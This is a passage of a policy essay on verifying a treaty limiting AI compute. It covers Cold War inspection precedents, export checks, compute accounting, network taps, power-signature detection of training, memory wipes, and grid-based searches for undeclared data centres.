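Inspectors could also live at the site and watch its exits, a method called portal monitoring. Inspectors monitored missile factories this way under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* recounts that thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the gates of the Hercules plant, which had made Pershing II missiles. The Americans chose to monitor the plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, which had made the SS-20.

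The work was monotonous and needed a lot of people. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the Soviet inspectors in Utah worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals, checked every vehicle that left and patrolled the perimeter at random times. At Votkinsk, 30 Americans took 12-hour turns sitting in a small metal building, day and night, all year round.

The most serious dispute there was about CargoScan, an American X-ray machine that could produce an image of a missile inside a railway wagon. The two governments had agreed on equipment and procedures in December 1989, but in February 1990 Soviet officials objected to how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, operate the machine and protect people from the X-rays. On 1 March, a wagon with a missile arrived at the gate, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan it.

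The Americans watched the wagon for over a week before the Soviet side took it away, and two more missiles then left without a scan. The Soviet side let the Americans only measure the wagons by hand and, in the first case, look into the opened missile canister. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks they agreed on changes to the procedures, and CargoScan was in use by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

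It is encouraging that two rivals resolved a serious dispute within a month and that the inspections continued, but the missiles had already gone by then. A shipment of AI chips that left a data centre during a similar dispute might be impossible to find again, so an agreement should require disputed shipments to stay in place until the two sides settle the matter.

In addition to the inspections at the gates, American inspectors carried out 452 others, including initial counts and visits to watch missiles being destroyed, and their agency escorted 270 foreign teams, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Permanent monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START I until that treaty expired in December 2009. New START had no permanent monitoring and relied on short visits, notifications and the identifiers on each missile.

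Nobody seems to know exactly what the INF inspections cost. *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that government departments did not always record treaty costs separately and left out the salaries of full-time military staff. It also concluded that inspectors, escorts and interpreters had to be in place four to six months before a treaty took effect. MIRI's plan to secure the largest clusters on the first day would need at least as much preparation.

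By a rough estimate, permanent teams of inspectors would be reasonable at the largest data centres. If each inspector cost $300,000 a year, including housing and travel, a team of 30 would cost $9 million a year. That is 0.3% of the price of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s, but 29% at a site with 1,000. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor smaller sites through cameras and visits, or the operators would have to move their chips elsewhere.

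Guards at a data centre would probably notice someone removing an eight-chip H100 server, which weighs about 130 kilograms. But single chips are easy to carry out, as they are at a chip plant, so inspectors would have to search people as well as vehicles. They would also have to check what comes in, because a state could hide extra chips among the registered ones at a declared site.

### Protecting the operator's secrets

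*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that on-site inspections may seem intrusive and raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty. A data centre may hold model weights worth billions of dollars, customers' data and new designs for chips and networks. Baker and colleagues consider a verification method acceptable only if it protects models, data and code from theft. Inspectors can count chips without seeing the models, data, code or designs.

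The simplest protection is to control where inspectors go. The Americans at Votkinsk lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a day in advance to leave. The Soviet side often refused, and when it agreed, it sent escorts with them. At a data centre, escorts could take inspectors along a fixed route, as long as the route passed every room on the plans and the inspectors could choose which racks to examine.

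Operators could also cover sensitive equipment. Under START I, the host could put covers over the warheads on a missile while inspectors counted the shapes underneath. This is riskier with computers, because a covered rack could contain undeclared AI chips. A power meter would help to detect them, because four H100 servers draw almost 40 kilowatts, far more than most racks of ordinary computers. But the operator could switch the chips off before the visit, so inspectors would sometimes have to look under the cover, or have someone from a third country whom both sides trusted do it.

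Inspectors would leave their phones, laptops and cameras outside, since any of these could record secrets or carry malicious software. They would still need equipment to test chips, so they could bring several identical devices and let the host pick one for the inspection and another to take apart. The host would also read the test program in advance, and clear the server's memory before and after running it, so that no part of an AI model was left for the program to copy.

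The last precaution is to limit what leaves the site. Inspectors might take away only a signed form with serial numbers, test results and seal numbers. Photographs would stay in a safe with two locks, one for each side, unless there was a dispute. The two sides should write these rules before the first visit to avoid an argument like the one over CargoScan, which was partly about the storage of tapes. In 1991, GAO recommended that governments let the companies affected by a treaty respond to proposals about their property. This also applies here because most AI data centres belong to companies.

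Even with these protections, an operator may refuse access to a room or a rack. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or as grounds to presume that the state is hiding one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, an operator could use confidentiality as an excuse to block an inspection.

### What American export officers check now

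In an end-use check, American officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether it has the goods and is using them as promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 financial year, all but 54 of them after shipment. They covered every kind of controlled product, so only some involved AI chips.

Export control officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that there were only 12 of these officers in June 2025 and that the bureau wanted 30. Twelve officers would have had to do about 135 checks each that year, which leaves little time for a visit that lasts several days. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that the bureau's whole enforcement branch had $87 million in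 the 2025 financial year. That is less than 0.1% of what Nvidia earned from data-centre computing in the year to January 2025.

For the 2027 financial year, the Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* says that $151.9 million of this would pay for 290 new special agents and raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65.

More staff will not solve every problem. In June 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined the 642 post-shipment checs that the bureau had selected for China and Hong Kong over five financial years. The bureau selected roughly one in 14,600 of the about 9.3 million exports in that time. Its staff look for the riskiest shipments, which is a sensible way to find smugglers. But the sampling formula works only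 for random samples, so the results are weak evidence about the shipments nobody checked.

The auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open in the bureau's computer system, and that officers had never carried out 23 of those. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put a Chinese company on a watch list after an unsatisfactory result. The system could not send reminders, and managers learned of the problem only from the audit. The bureau accepted the auditors' recommendations. An international inspectorate would face the same risk, on a larger scale, of failing to act on its inspectors' reports.

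### Private auditors and video walkthroughs

The think tank IAPS has proposed that private companies do much of this work. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire an auditor accredited by the bureau. For AI chips, the auditor would make random visits, check that the number of servers is correct and examine a few of them closely. No such accreditation system exists yet.

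Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the price of the chips. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a team that has to travel and test hundreds of chips, but possible for a local auditor making a short visit.

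The estimate also depends on how concentrated the chips are. Six months of visits would amount to 420 inspections. If the chips were split evenly among about 140 sites, with some 7,000 at each, those inspections would have a 95% chance of reaching any particular site. Many more visits would be needed if the chips were scattered over thousands of small sites. Even at the right site, inspectors might not notice that one chip is missing.

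Private auditors have a conflict of interest, because the importer who pays them would prefer a clean report. Under the proposal, the bureau would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out. It could also repeat a random selection of the audits itself. In an international agreement, private auditors could help a government keep its own register accurate, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept their findings without sending its own inspectors.

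Auditors could inspect a data centre by video, which is cheaper than travelling there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), an IAPS report on methods that could be ready in about a year, describes walkthroughs in which an auditor tells someone at the site where to point the camera. The auditor could ask to see a particular rack or serial number without warning. But the owner could still stage what the camera shows or generate a false video with AI, and dummy servers would look as convincing on video as they do in person. Avellar considers visits too costly for routine use and, like CSET, suggests using timed replies to decide where to look more closely.

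A November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives the bureau more to check. Overseas data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries have 90 days to obtain a licence. Counting the chips in these data centres would not reveal who was using them.

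## Checking what the chips at a declared site are used for

A data centre can be used to break an agreement even if it passes every check on its hardware. Suppose a state declares a site with 100,000 H100s and says that they are used for inference, which means running finished models to answer users' questions. If the operator secretly diverts 5% of the site's capacity to training, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the size that MIRI's draft would ban, in a little over two days. A chip balance or a location check would not reveal the run, because no chip would be missing or have moved.

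To rule this out, inspectors need evidence about the computation itself, and they must get it without learning the operator's model weights or reading its users' messages.

### Making the computation add up

In compute accounting, inspectors estimate how much computation a site performed and check that the declared workloads explain nearly all of it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The simplest uses chip-hours. If the declared workloads needed *D* operations, each chip can in theory perform *R* operations an hour, and a well-run workload achieves a share *u* of that speed, then the declared work explains

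$$H = \frac{D}{R\,u} \text{ chip-hours}.$$

Take a site where 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. An H100 can in theory perform about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour in 16-bit arithmetic, and training commonly achieves about half of that. If the operator declares a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, this explains

$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{25}}{3.6 \times 10^{18} \times 0.5} \approx 6.7 \text{ million chip-hours}.$$

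The other half a million chip-hours would be enough for a secret run of almost 10^24 FLOP. But an honest operator whose chips achieved 46% of their theoretical speed instead of 50% would leave the same gap. Efficiency can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload and the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume a high efficiency, so that a violator has little spare capacity to hide, and that they help honest operators reach it.

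The second option is to measure the chips' power use and convert it into a number of operations:

$$N = \int P(t)\, e(t)\, dt,$$

where *P* is the power at time *t* and *e* is the number of operations per unit of energy. The difficulty is *e*, which depends on the chip's temperature, the type of arithmetic and how often the chip fetches data from memory. During training, chips also repeat some calculations to avoid storing the results, so they may perform more operations than the declared model strictly needs.

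The third option is to compare power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. All three options leave a margin of error, so they suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of unexplained computing. The same share will become more dangerous as algorithms improve.

### Evidence from inside the chip

The AI chip itself could provide the most detailed evidence. Many chips have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each workload, stating which model, code and data the chip used. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that hardware could report how much computing a training run used and which chips worked on it together. They also discuss offline licensing, where a chip works only while it holds a valid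 licence. This would enforce an agreement as well as verify it, but Chinese officials already suspect that Nvidia's chips contain this kind of remote control.

Some of the technology is on sale. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's data. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic.

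These features are unlikely to withstand a determined government, though. Baker and colleagues note that researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies, and that in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own related technologies and those of its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

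A more basic obstacle is that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Certificates from a rival's chips would therefore be as hard to trust as the keys used for location checks. The researchers see more promise in separate devices, which can be simpler and which both sides can examine or even build together.

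### Recording the traffic

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing along a cable. Tapping the connections between individual AI chips would reveal the most, but they carry terabytes a second through proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign to allow this. The connections between servers are slower and easier to tap, but a single tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

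Cankaya's 2026 working paper from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes tapping only the links between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The operator would keep the data, and the tap would send inspectors only hashes, the short codes that a state could also use to seal its declaration. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers, which would check it against the hashes.

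The operator also needs to know that the tap is not sending out secrets. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, and the operator would recalculate each hash to confirm that the tap had sent nothing else. The splitter is little more than fused glass fibres, so both sides could examine it under a microscope, and neither would have to trust the other's electronics.

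*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a more detailed design for such a tap. According to the paper, a tap at the edge of a site makes it hard to get the results of a secret workload out, but does not directly prevent the workload itself. Taps on the internal network could add evidence about the computation. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 similar devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. But stock exchanges install such equipment to keep their own records, while a version for an arms agreement would have to work inside a rival's building.

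### Power and other physical signals

Sensors for power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions are cheaper and less intrusive, and engineers can attach them to existing chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports a test in which a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A statistical model learned the patterns in the current while the chip was idle or doing inference, then flagged anything different, so it did not need examples of forbidden work.

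The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The software in earlier studies had learned from labelled examples how to recognise training. It was 97% or 98% accurate under ordinary conditions, but its detection rate fell as low as 43% for some disguises it had not seen before.

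These are very good results for one chip, but a large site would produce many false alarms. The estimate of one alarm every 8.8 hours per chip is uncertain because it rests on a single event, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving strangely at once, as they would in a large training run.

Kimpson's AI model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters, whereas the largest models have a trillion or more. The test did not include an operator who adapts to the monitor. The monitor's success also depended on good recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. With another faulty set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms that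 could have revealed the mistake.

Inspectors could expose a silent failure like this by running a known training workload and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's known training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17% of it. An operator might also tamper with the recordings, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording process.

### Re-running a small sample

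Taps and certificates leave records of what the chips did, and inspectors could check whether those records are true by repeating some of the work on a separate cluster that they trust. For inference, they would give the recorded question to the recorded model and compare its answer with the recorded one. For training, they would start from one saved version of the model, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved version.

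A small sample can be enough to detect false records, as it is for missing chips. Suppose a site produces 10 million records of equal size a day and 10,000 of them, or 0.1%, are false. Inspectors who re-run 3,000 records at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, while repeating only 0.03% of the work. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1% of the capacity is 100 chips, which would need almost four months to perform 10^24 FLOP. In that time, the operator would have to pass more than a hundred of these daily checks.

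Re-running a sample of workloads can show that the operator's records are accurate, but not that they are complete, because inspectors cannot re-run a workload that the operator never recorded. Re-running must therefore be combined with compute accounting or with taps that the operator cannot bypass.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that software can reproduce inference bit for bit if the operator records details such as the chip model, the software version and the number of requests that the chip processed together. The operator does not have to slow down its work, and inspectors do not need the same kind of chip. Before this, it had seemed that inspectors would have to accept approximate matches, because AI chips round their results and the rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. The same model can therefore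 give slightly different results on different equipment, and a violator could hide information in these differences if inspectors accepted approximate matches.

That removes a serious obstacle for inference, although Cankaya's software is a proof of concept and not yet fast. Training is harder to check, and Baker and colleagues report that researchers have run only limited experiments on detecting fabricated training records. A mismatch does not prove cheating, since a faulty chip or a software bug can also cause one, so the two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

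### Limiting bandwidth and wiping memory

An agreement that only needs to rule out training at a site could make training impractical there instead of checking what the chips are used for. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes two measures of this kind, and an online assessment in 2026 estimated their effect. The assessment aimed to slow training by a factor of 1,000. Plan A's optimistic estimate is that 0.1% of the world's computing power might escape monitoring, so slowing the monitored chips further would help little while the unmonitored ones ran at full speed.

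The first measure is to restrict communication. Racks of AI chips usually have two networks. A fast internal one lets them exchange updates during training, and a slower one carries users' requests and the model's answers. Plan A would physically remove the fast one. The assessment found that this would not be enough, because the remaining network might still carry about 1 terabyte a second per rack, compared with 4 for the fast one. (These two figures came from ChatGPT and are very uncertain.)

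The assessment therefore added a limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack, which should be enough for text. A full update for a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so sending it would take

$$\frac{10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{10^{7} \text{ bytes per second}} = 10^{5} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 28 hours, instead of one second. Some training methods communicate much less. Extrapolating from a model with 72 billion parameters, the assessment estimated that the limit might slow these methods only about tenfold, which is far short of its target. Nobody has tested them at the scale of the largest models under such a limit. The limit would also get in the way of legitimate services that generate or analyse video.

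The second measure is to wipe each rack's memory regularly. Inspectors would fill the memory with random data and ask for randomly chosen parts of it back. If the rack returned them correctly and quickly enough, inspectors would know that the memory had no room for anything else. The operator would then reload an approved model. A wipe destroys any training progress that has not left the rack, so wipes would work well with a bandwidth limit if done more than once a day.

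Wiping racks regularly is not yet practical. In a first test, the engineering company Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to wipe a rack and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. Even one wipe a week would take up a seventh of the rack's working time. Most of the delay comes from solid-state drives. A contributor to Plan A suggested keeping the drives outside the racks, which might reduce a wipe to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then take up 3% of the working time.

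Both measures require the operator to reveal almost nothing. But they are no use at a site where the agreement allows some training, and they cannot show whether an approved model is doing forbidden work.

### Who gets to see the data

Re-running requires much more disclosure, because the computers doing it must process the operator's model and its users' messages. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. The operator's own site would produce hashes of all its work, using either added verification hardware or the confidential computing in its existing chips. The operator would later send encrypted data to the neutral site, where computers would confirm that the data matched the hashes, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

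The Oxford researchers think the network devices might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and install, and that the whole system could be working within a few years. They leave open how difficult and expensive it would be to use them on a large scale. The estimate of a few years assumes a political commitment that no government has made.

Cankaya proposes keeping the data inside the operator's building, so that the operator's secrets never leave it, even in encrypted form. Three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, would run the same checks in a sealed area, and no result could leave unless all three clusters produced the same one. However, every data centre would need its own sealed area, and each would be another place where secrets could leak. A neutral data centre would be easier to guard, but a single breach there could expose the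 secrets of several countries.

How bad a leak would be depends on what is leaked. If a dishonest device could send out 1,000 bits a second unnoticed, it would take some 250 years to steal a model with a trillion parameters, which contains about 8 trillion bits. But a new training method might fit into a few pages of text. At 10 kilobytes, it would leak in 80 seconds, as would a confidential conversation of the same length.

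Limiting how fast data can leak therefore protects a model far better than it protects algorithms or users. A tighter restriction would release only a "pass" or "fail" for each check. Even if a device were rigged to encode data in every answer, 3,000 checks could leak no more than 375 bytes, and the false answers would soon cause a dispute.

Re-running work on the inspecting side's machines could expose algorithms and users' data, which the online assessment considered a serious weakness of the method. The Plan A contributor replied that the plan would make most of this information public anyway, but agreed that the risk needs more study for less open versions of the plan. The reply is reasonable for algorithms but much less convincing for private conversations and military work.

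Inspectors could avoid most of the problem by letting the operator re-run the work on its own machines and comparing only the hashes. But the inspectors could not then read the program, which might secretly be training a model. In 2026, Reuter and colleagues proposed requiring the operator to reproduce each output from a fixed model using only a small amount of input and computing. A normal answer needs at most about a million tokens (word fragments) of input, while a large training run might use a trillion, so training would exceed the limit a millionfold. This approach looks promising because it does not depend on understanding the operator's code, but it is very new.

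Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, would go further by letting an operator prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. In the online assessment's small experiments, generating a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. A site that spent 0.1% of its capacity on proofs could therefore check only about one token in a billion. The assessment first estimated that a violator could smuggle out a few gigabytes before getting caught, then corrected this to tens of terabytes and still called it acceptable. That seems too relaxed, because a single terabyte can hold a trillion-parameter model.

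### How ready the methods are

In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed the main technical problems that researchers had to solve and said that most were receiving little or no attention. The newer prototypes solve parts of some of them:

| Method | Most advanced demonstration | Main problem still to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Confidential computing in commercial chips | Making the features withstand a government, and checking that a chip matches its published design |
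| Recording traffic | Commercial taps in other industries, and designs for AI data centres | Showing from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work |
| Physical sensors | Kimpson's test on one chip | Predicting the signals of a large workload on thousands of chips |
| Re-running work | Cankaya's exact reproduction of inference | Detecting fabricated training records |
| Bandwidth limits | Calculations only | Measuring how far they slow the training of the largest models |
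| Memory wipes | Amodo Design's test on one rack | Wiping all storage in minutes instead of a day |

No group has yet combined these methods at a working data centre. In August 2026, IFP, an American think tank, proposed that the US government and AI companies set up a consortium to do so. The consortium would first give researchers access to hardware. This access is a major bottleneck because one modern rack can cost over $3 million and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. The consortium would then build a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify all the work, and invite intelligence agencies to try to defeat the monitoring.

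IFP also suggests a competition in which teams sign mock agreements about clusters that draw less than a megawatt. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. This would provide evidence that is almost absent today, since in most tests the same researchers designed both the monitor and the attempts to evade it.

A pilot would also show what verification costs. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a site with 100,000 H100s, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million. Expertise is a constraint too, as IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on this technology. If governments wanted a reliable agreement before the technology was ready, IFP expects that they would have to use blunter methods, such as large-scale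 inspections or shutting data centres down.

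## Looking for undeclared sites in electricity use

A state can leave a data centre off its declaration, but the site still needs electricity. Utilities have for years used electricity consumption to find hidden cannabis farms and bitcoin miners, including some that used no more power than two AI servers. A cluster hidden by a government is harder to find, because the government may control the grid, the meters and the records.

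### From chips to megawatts

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or about 1.28 kilowatts with its share of the server. To get from there to a whole site, Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for other computing equipment, then multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overheads at peak. A site with *N* H100s therefore needs a peak supply of

$$P = N \times 1.28 \text{ kW} \times 1.14 \times (1.2 \text{ to } 1.4),$$

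or about 1.7 to 2 kilowatts per chip.

Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips at about 14.3 kilowatts and 18 H100-equivalents. That is 0.79 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 38% less than in an H100 server.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | H100 chips alone | Whole site with H100s | Whole site with B200s |
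|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 1.7 to 2 MW | 1.1 to 1.3 MW |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 17 to 20 MW | 11 to 13 MW |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 170 to 200 MW | 110 to 130 MW |

One liquid-cooled Blackwell server needs only 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips are probably even more efficient. These efficiency gains steadily weaken the method. If inspectors could find every unexplained load above 10 megawatts, a state could still hide 5,000 to 6,000 H100s, or B200s equivalent to 8,000 to 9,000 H100s.

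### Who can see the power supply

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer meters | Utilities | How much each customer uses, and when |
| Meters on local power lines | Grid operators | The total load on a line, including stolen power |
| Grid connection requests | Utilities and regulators | The size and location of a planned site |
| Substations and transmission lines | Anyone with satellite images | Roughly how much power a site could draw |
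| Gas turbines and backup generators | Regulators, and anyone with aerial images | Whether a site makes its own power, and roughly how much |
| Orders for transformers and cooling equipment | Manufacturers and installers | The size of a planned site, and perhaps its address |

Connection requests can reveal a site long before it opens. Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026) reports that a large data centre often takes two to five years to build and connect, while new transmission lines and other grid upgrades can take more than ten. A state that wanted an undeclared site quickly would therefore do better to convert a factory that already has a large connection. Grid operators have their own reasons to watch data centres. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) reports that NERC, the North American grid watchdog, issued its highest-level alert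 about data centres' electricity demand in May 2026.

Combining several kinds of evidence can give a fairly good estimate of a site's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on substations, turbines, cooling equipment, chips and direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. But nobody was hiding that site, and some of the evidence came from the companies involved.

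A site can avoid the grid by generating its own electricity, though turbines are hard to hide. xAI ran 20 gas turbines without permits before its Colossus data centre in Tennessee had its full grid connection. ARI, an American advocacy group, says this was discovered only through flights that civil-society groups had commissioned. A gas plant that supplies 20 megawatts at 40% efficiency also burns about 110,000 cubic metres of gas a day, which would usually require a pipeline. A naval reactor would not need a pipeline, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* points out that a state could put the data centre inside a power plant.

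Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and private documents could also reveal hidden data centres, because these sites use many specialised components besides chips. Cooling equipment is probably more revealing than transformers, which every large factory needs. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) gives 30 to 100 kilowatts for an AI rack, compared with 7 to 10 for a conventional one, so inspectors would have reason to question a factory that ordered cooling for racks of that density. Nobody seems to have tested how many hidden sites such orders would reveal, and a state that makes its own equipment would leave no records with foreign suppliers.

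### What utilities can already find

Customer meters hold the most detailed records. The United States has almost 22 million commercial and industrial meters, and about 85% of them are smart meters that can record use every hour or 15 minutes. Parshall asked whether such data could reveal even a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster would use about 26 kilowatts on average, as much as 20 American homes, so it would be obvious on a household meter.

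Among businesses, the pattern of electricity use is more revealing than the amount. A site's load factor is its average load divided by its peak load. It is about 0.5 for a typical business, which uses much less power at night, and close to 1 for a cluster that trains around the clock. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six typically had a monthly load factor above 0.9. The buildings were not a random sample, but a small cluster with its own meter would probably stand out. An operator could disguise the pattern by running the cluster only half the time, but that would also halve the computation.

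Utilities have found smaller loads than this. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers whose use averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at up to 4,000 sites. The average was about 24 kilowatts per site, almost the same as a 16-chip cluster uses. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering local lines with the total on customers' meters and looked for thieves where the two didn't match. It cut the theft by more than 80%.

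This comparison, known as an energy balance, finds only electricity that is missing from the customer records. It would miss a hidden cluster whose operator paid the electricity bills, because the cluster's use would be in those records. But if a state deleted the cluster's meter from the records it gave to inspectors, the reading from the meter on the line would still include the cluster's load, so the two totals would differ.

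The balance also has to be precise. Parshall tested a balance on the campus network of the California Institute of Technology. Switching on a 26-kilowatt cluster would have changed the unexplained load by five to seven times its typical fluctuation, but by only slightly more than the biggest ordinary jump of the day. A cluster that was already running when monitoring began would have looked like a steady loss in the transformers. Nobody has repeated the test on a utility's lines, where more than a thousand customers may share a meter.

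### Telling a cluster from a smelter

A high load factor distinguishes an AI cluster from an office, but not from heavy industry. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as similar to a steady industrial load when measured hourly. An aluminium smelter also runs day and night, because the metal in its cells would solidify without power. Desalination plants and bitcoin mines can run continuously too, although their owners may cut back when electricity is expensive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also lists refrigerated buildings and telephone exchanges as flat loads, and cites a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts.

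An ordinary data centre handles millions of separate requests, so its load changes gradually as users come and go. The load from AI inference changes in much the same way, so it would not clearly show that a site contained AI chips.

The differences are clearer from second to second. Chips in a training run work in step, alternating between calculation, which takes a lot of power, and communication, which takes less. In a recorded training run on 16 H100s, the power rose and fell about every ten seconds. When a large run pauses, a site's load can drop to 20% or 25% of its maximum within seconds. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) contrasts this with the largest industrial loads, which change slowly. A bitcoin mine has thousands of similar machines, but they don't wait for one another, so their power use shouldn't rise and fall together.

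*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested software that looks for this rhythm in a whole data centre's power use. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. An operator who varied the work in each step as much as possible could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the software still detected at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments, the disguise also made training require roughly two to four times as much computation.

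These results come from simulated power data, and the software had to distinguish training from inference but not from a smelter. It can mistake other machines with a regular cycle for AI training. Real recordings are scarce, which is also why *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) had to use representative load profiles. There seem to be no published measurements that compare a large AI cluster with a smelter, a desalination plant and a bitcoin mine.

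Existing meters are also too slow. The software needs at least two readings a second, whereas a 15-minute average erases the pulses. Parshall found no American utility that collects readings that often from commercial meters outside pilot projects. For now, load shape could help inspectors check a suspicious site where they had installed a special meter, but it could not help them search a whole country.

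### Hiding behind a larger user

The main difficulty is that a state could put a cluster behind the meter of a large industrial plant, whose own demand would seem to account for the electricity. Parshall assumes the cluster would go unnoticed if it used less than a fifth of the plant's power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years, would average 32 megawatts, so it would need a plant that uses at least about 150 megawatts. The United States has only about 50 such industrial sites, all in well-documented industries such as oil refining, steel and aluminium, and inspectors could visit every one. Scher and colleagues make the same argument about aluminium smelters worldwide.

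A violator who splits a run across smaller clusters can choose from more possible sites, but inspectors also have more chances to find one of the clusters. About 235,000 American sites could host 16 H100s. A run of 10^26 FLOP in two years would need about 130 of them, and about 2,650 random inspections a year over that period would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, already carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

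This result looks much worse for the limit in MIRI's draft, because a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only one or two clusters of 16 H100s over the same two years. For a 95% chance of finding one, inspectors would have to visit 180,000 to 220,000 of the 235,000 sites. The estimates also assume that inspectors always notice a cluster when they visit its site. If they noticed it half the time, a search for a run spread over many sites would need about twice as many visits.

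Parshall also excludes data centres and cryptocurrency mines from the count of possible hosts, assuming that an agreement would require states to declare them. MIRI's draft would not require states to declare data centres without AI chips, but these might be the best hiding places because they already have power, cooling and network connections. Inspectors could visit the roughly 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

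A host could also cut its own production to make room for the cluster, keeping its total electricity demand the same. Parshall replies that the cut would appear in production and emissions statistics. That is a good answer when a company is cheating, but a government could falsify those statistics.

### Searching at home and abroad

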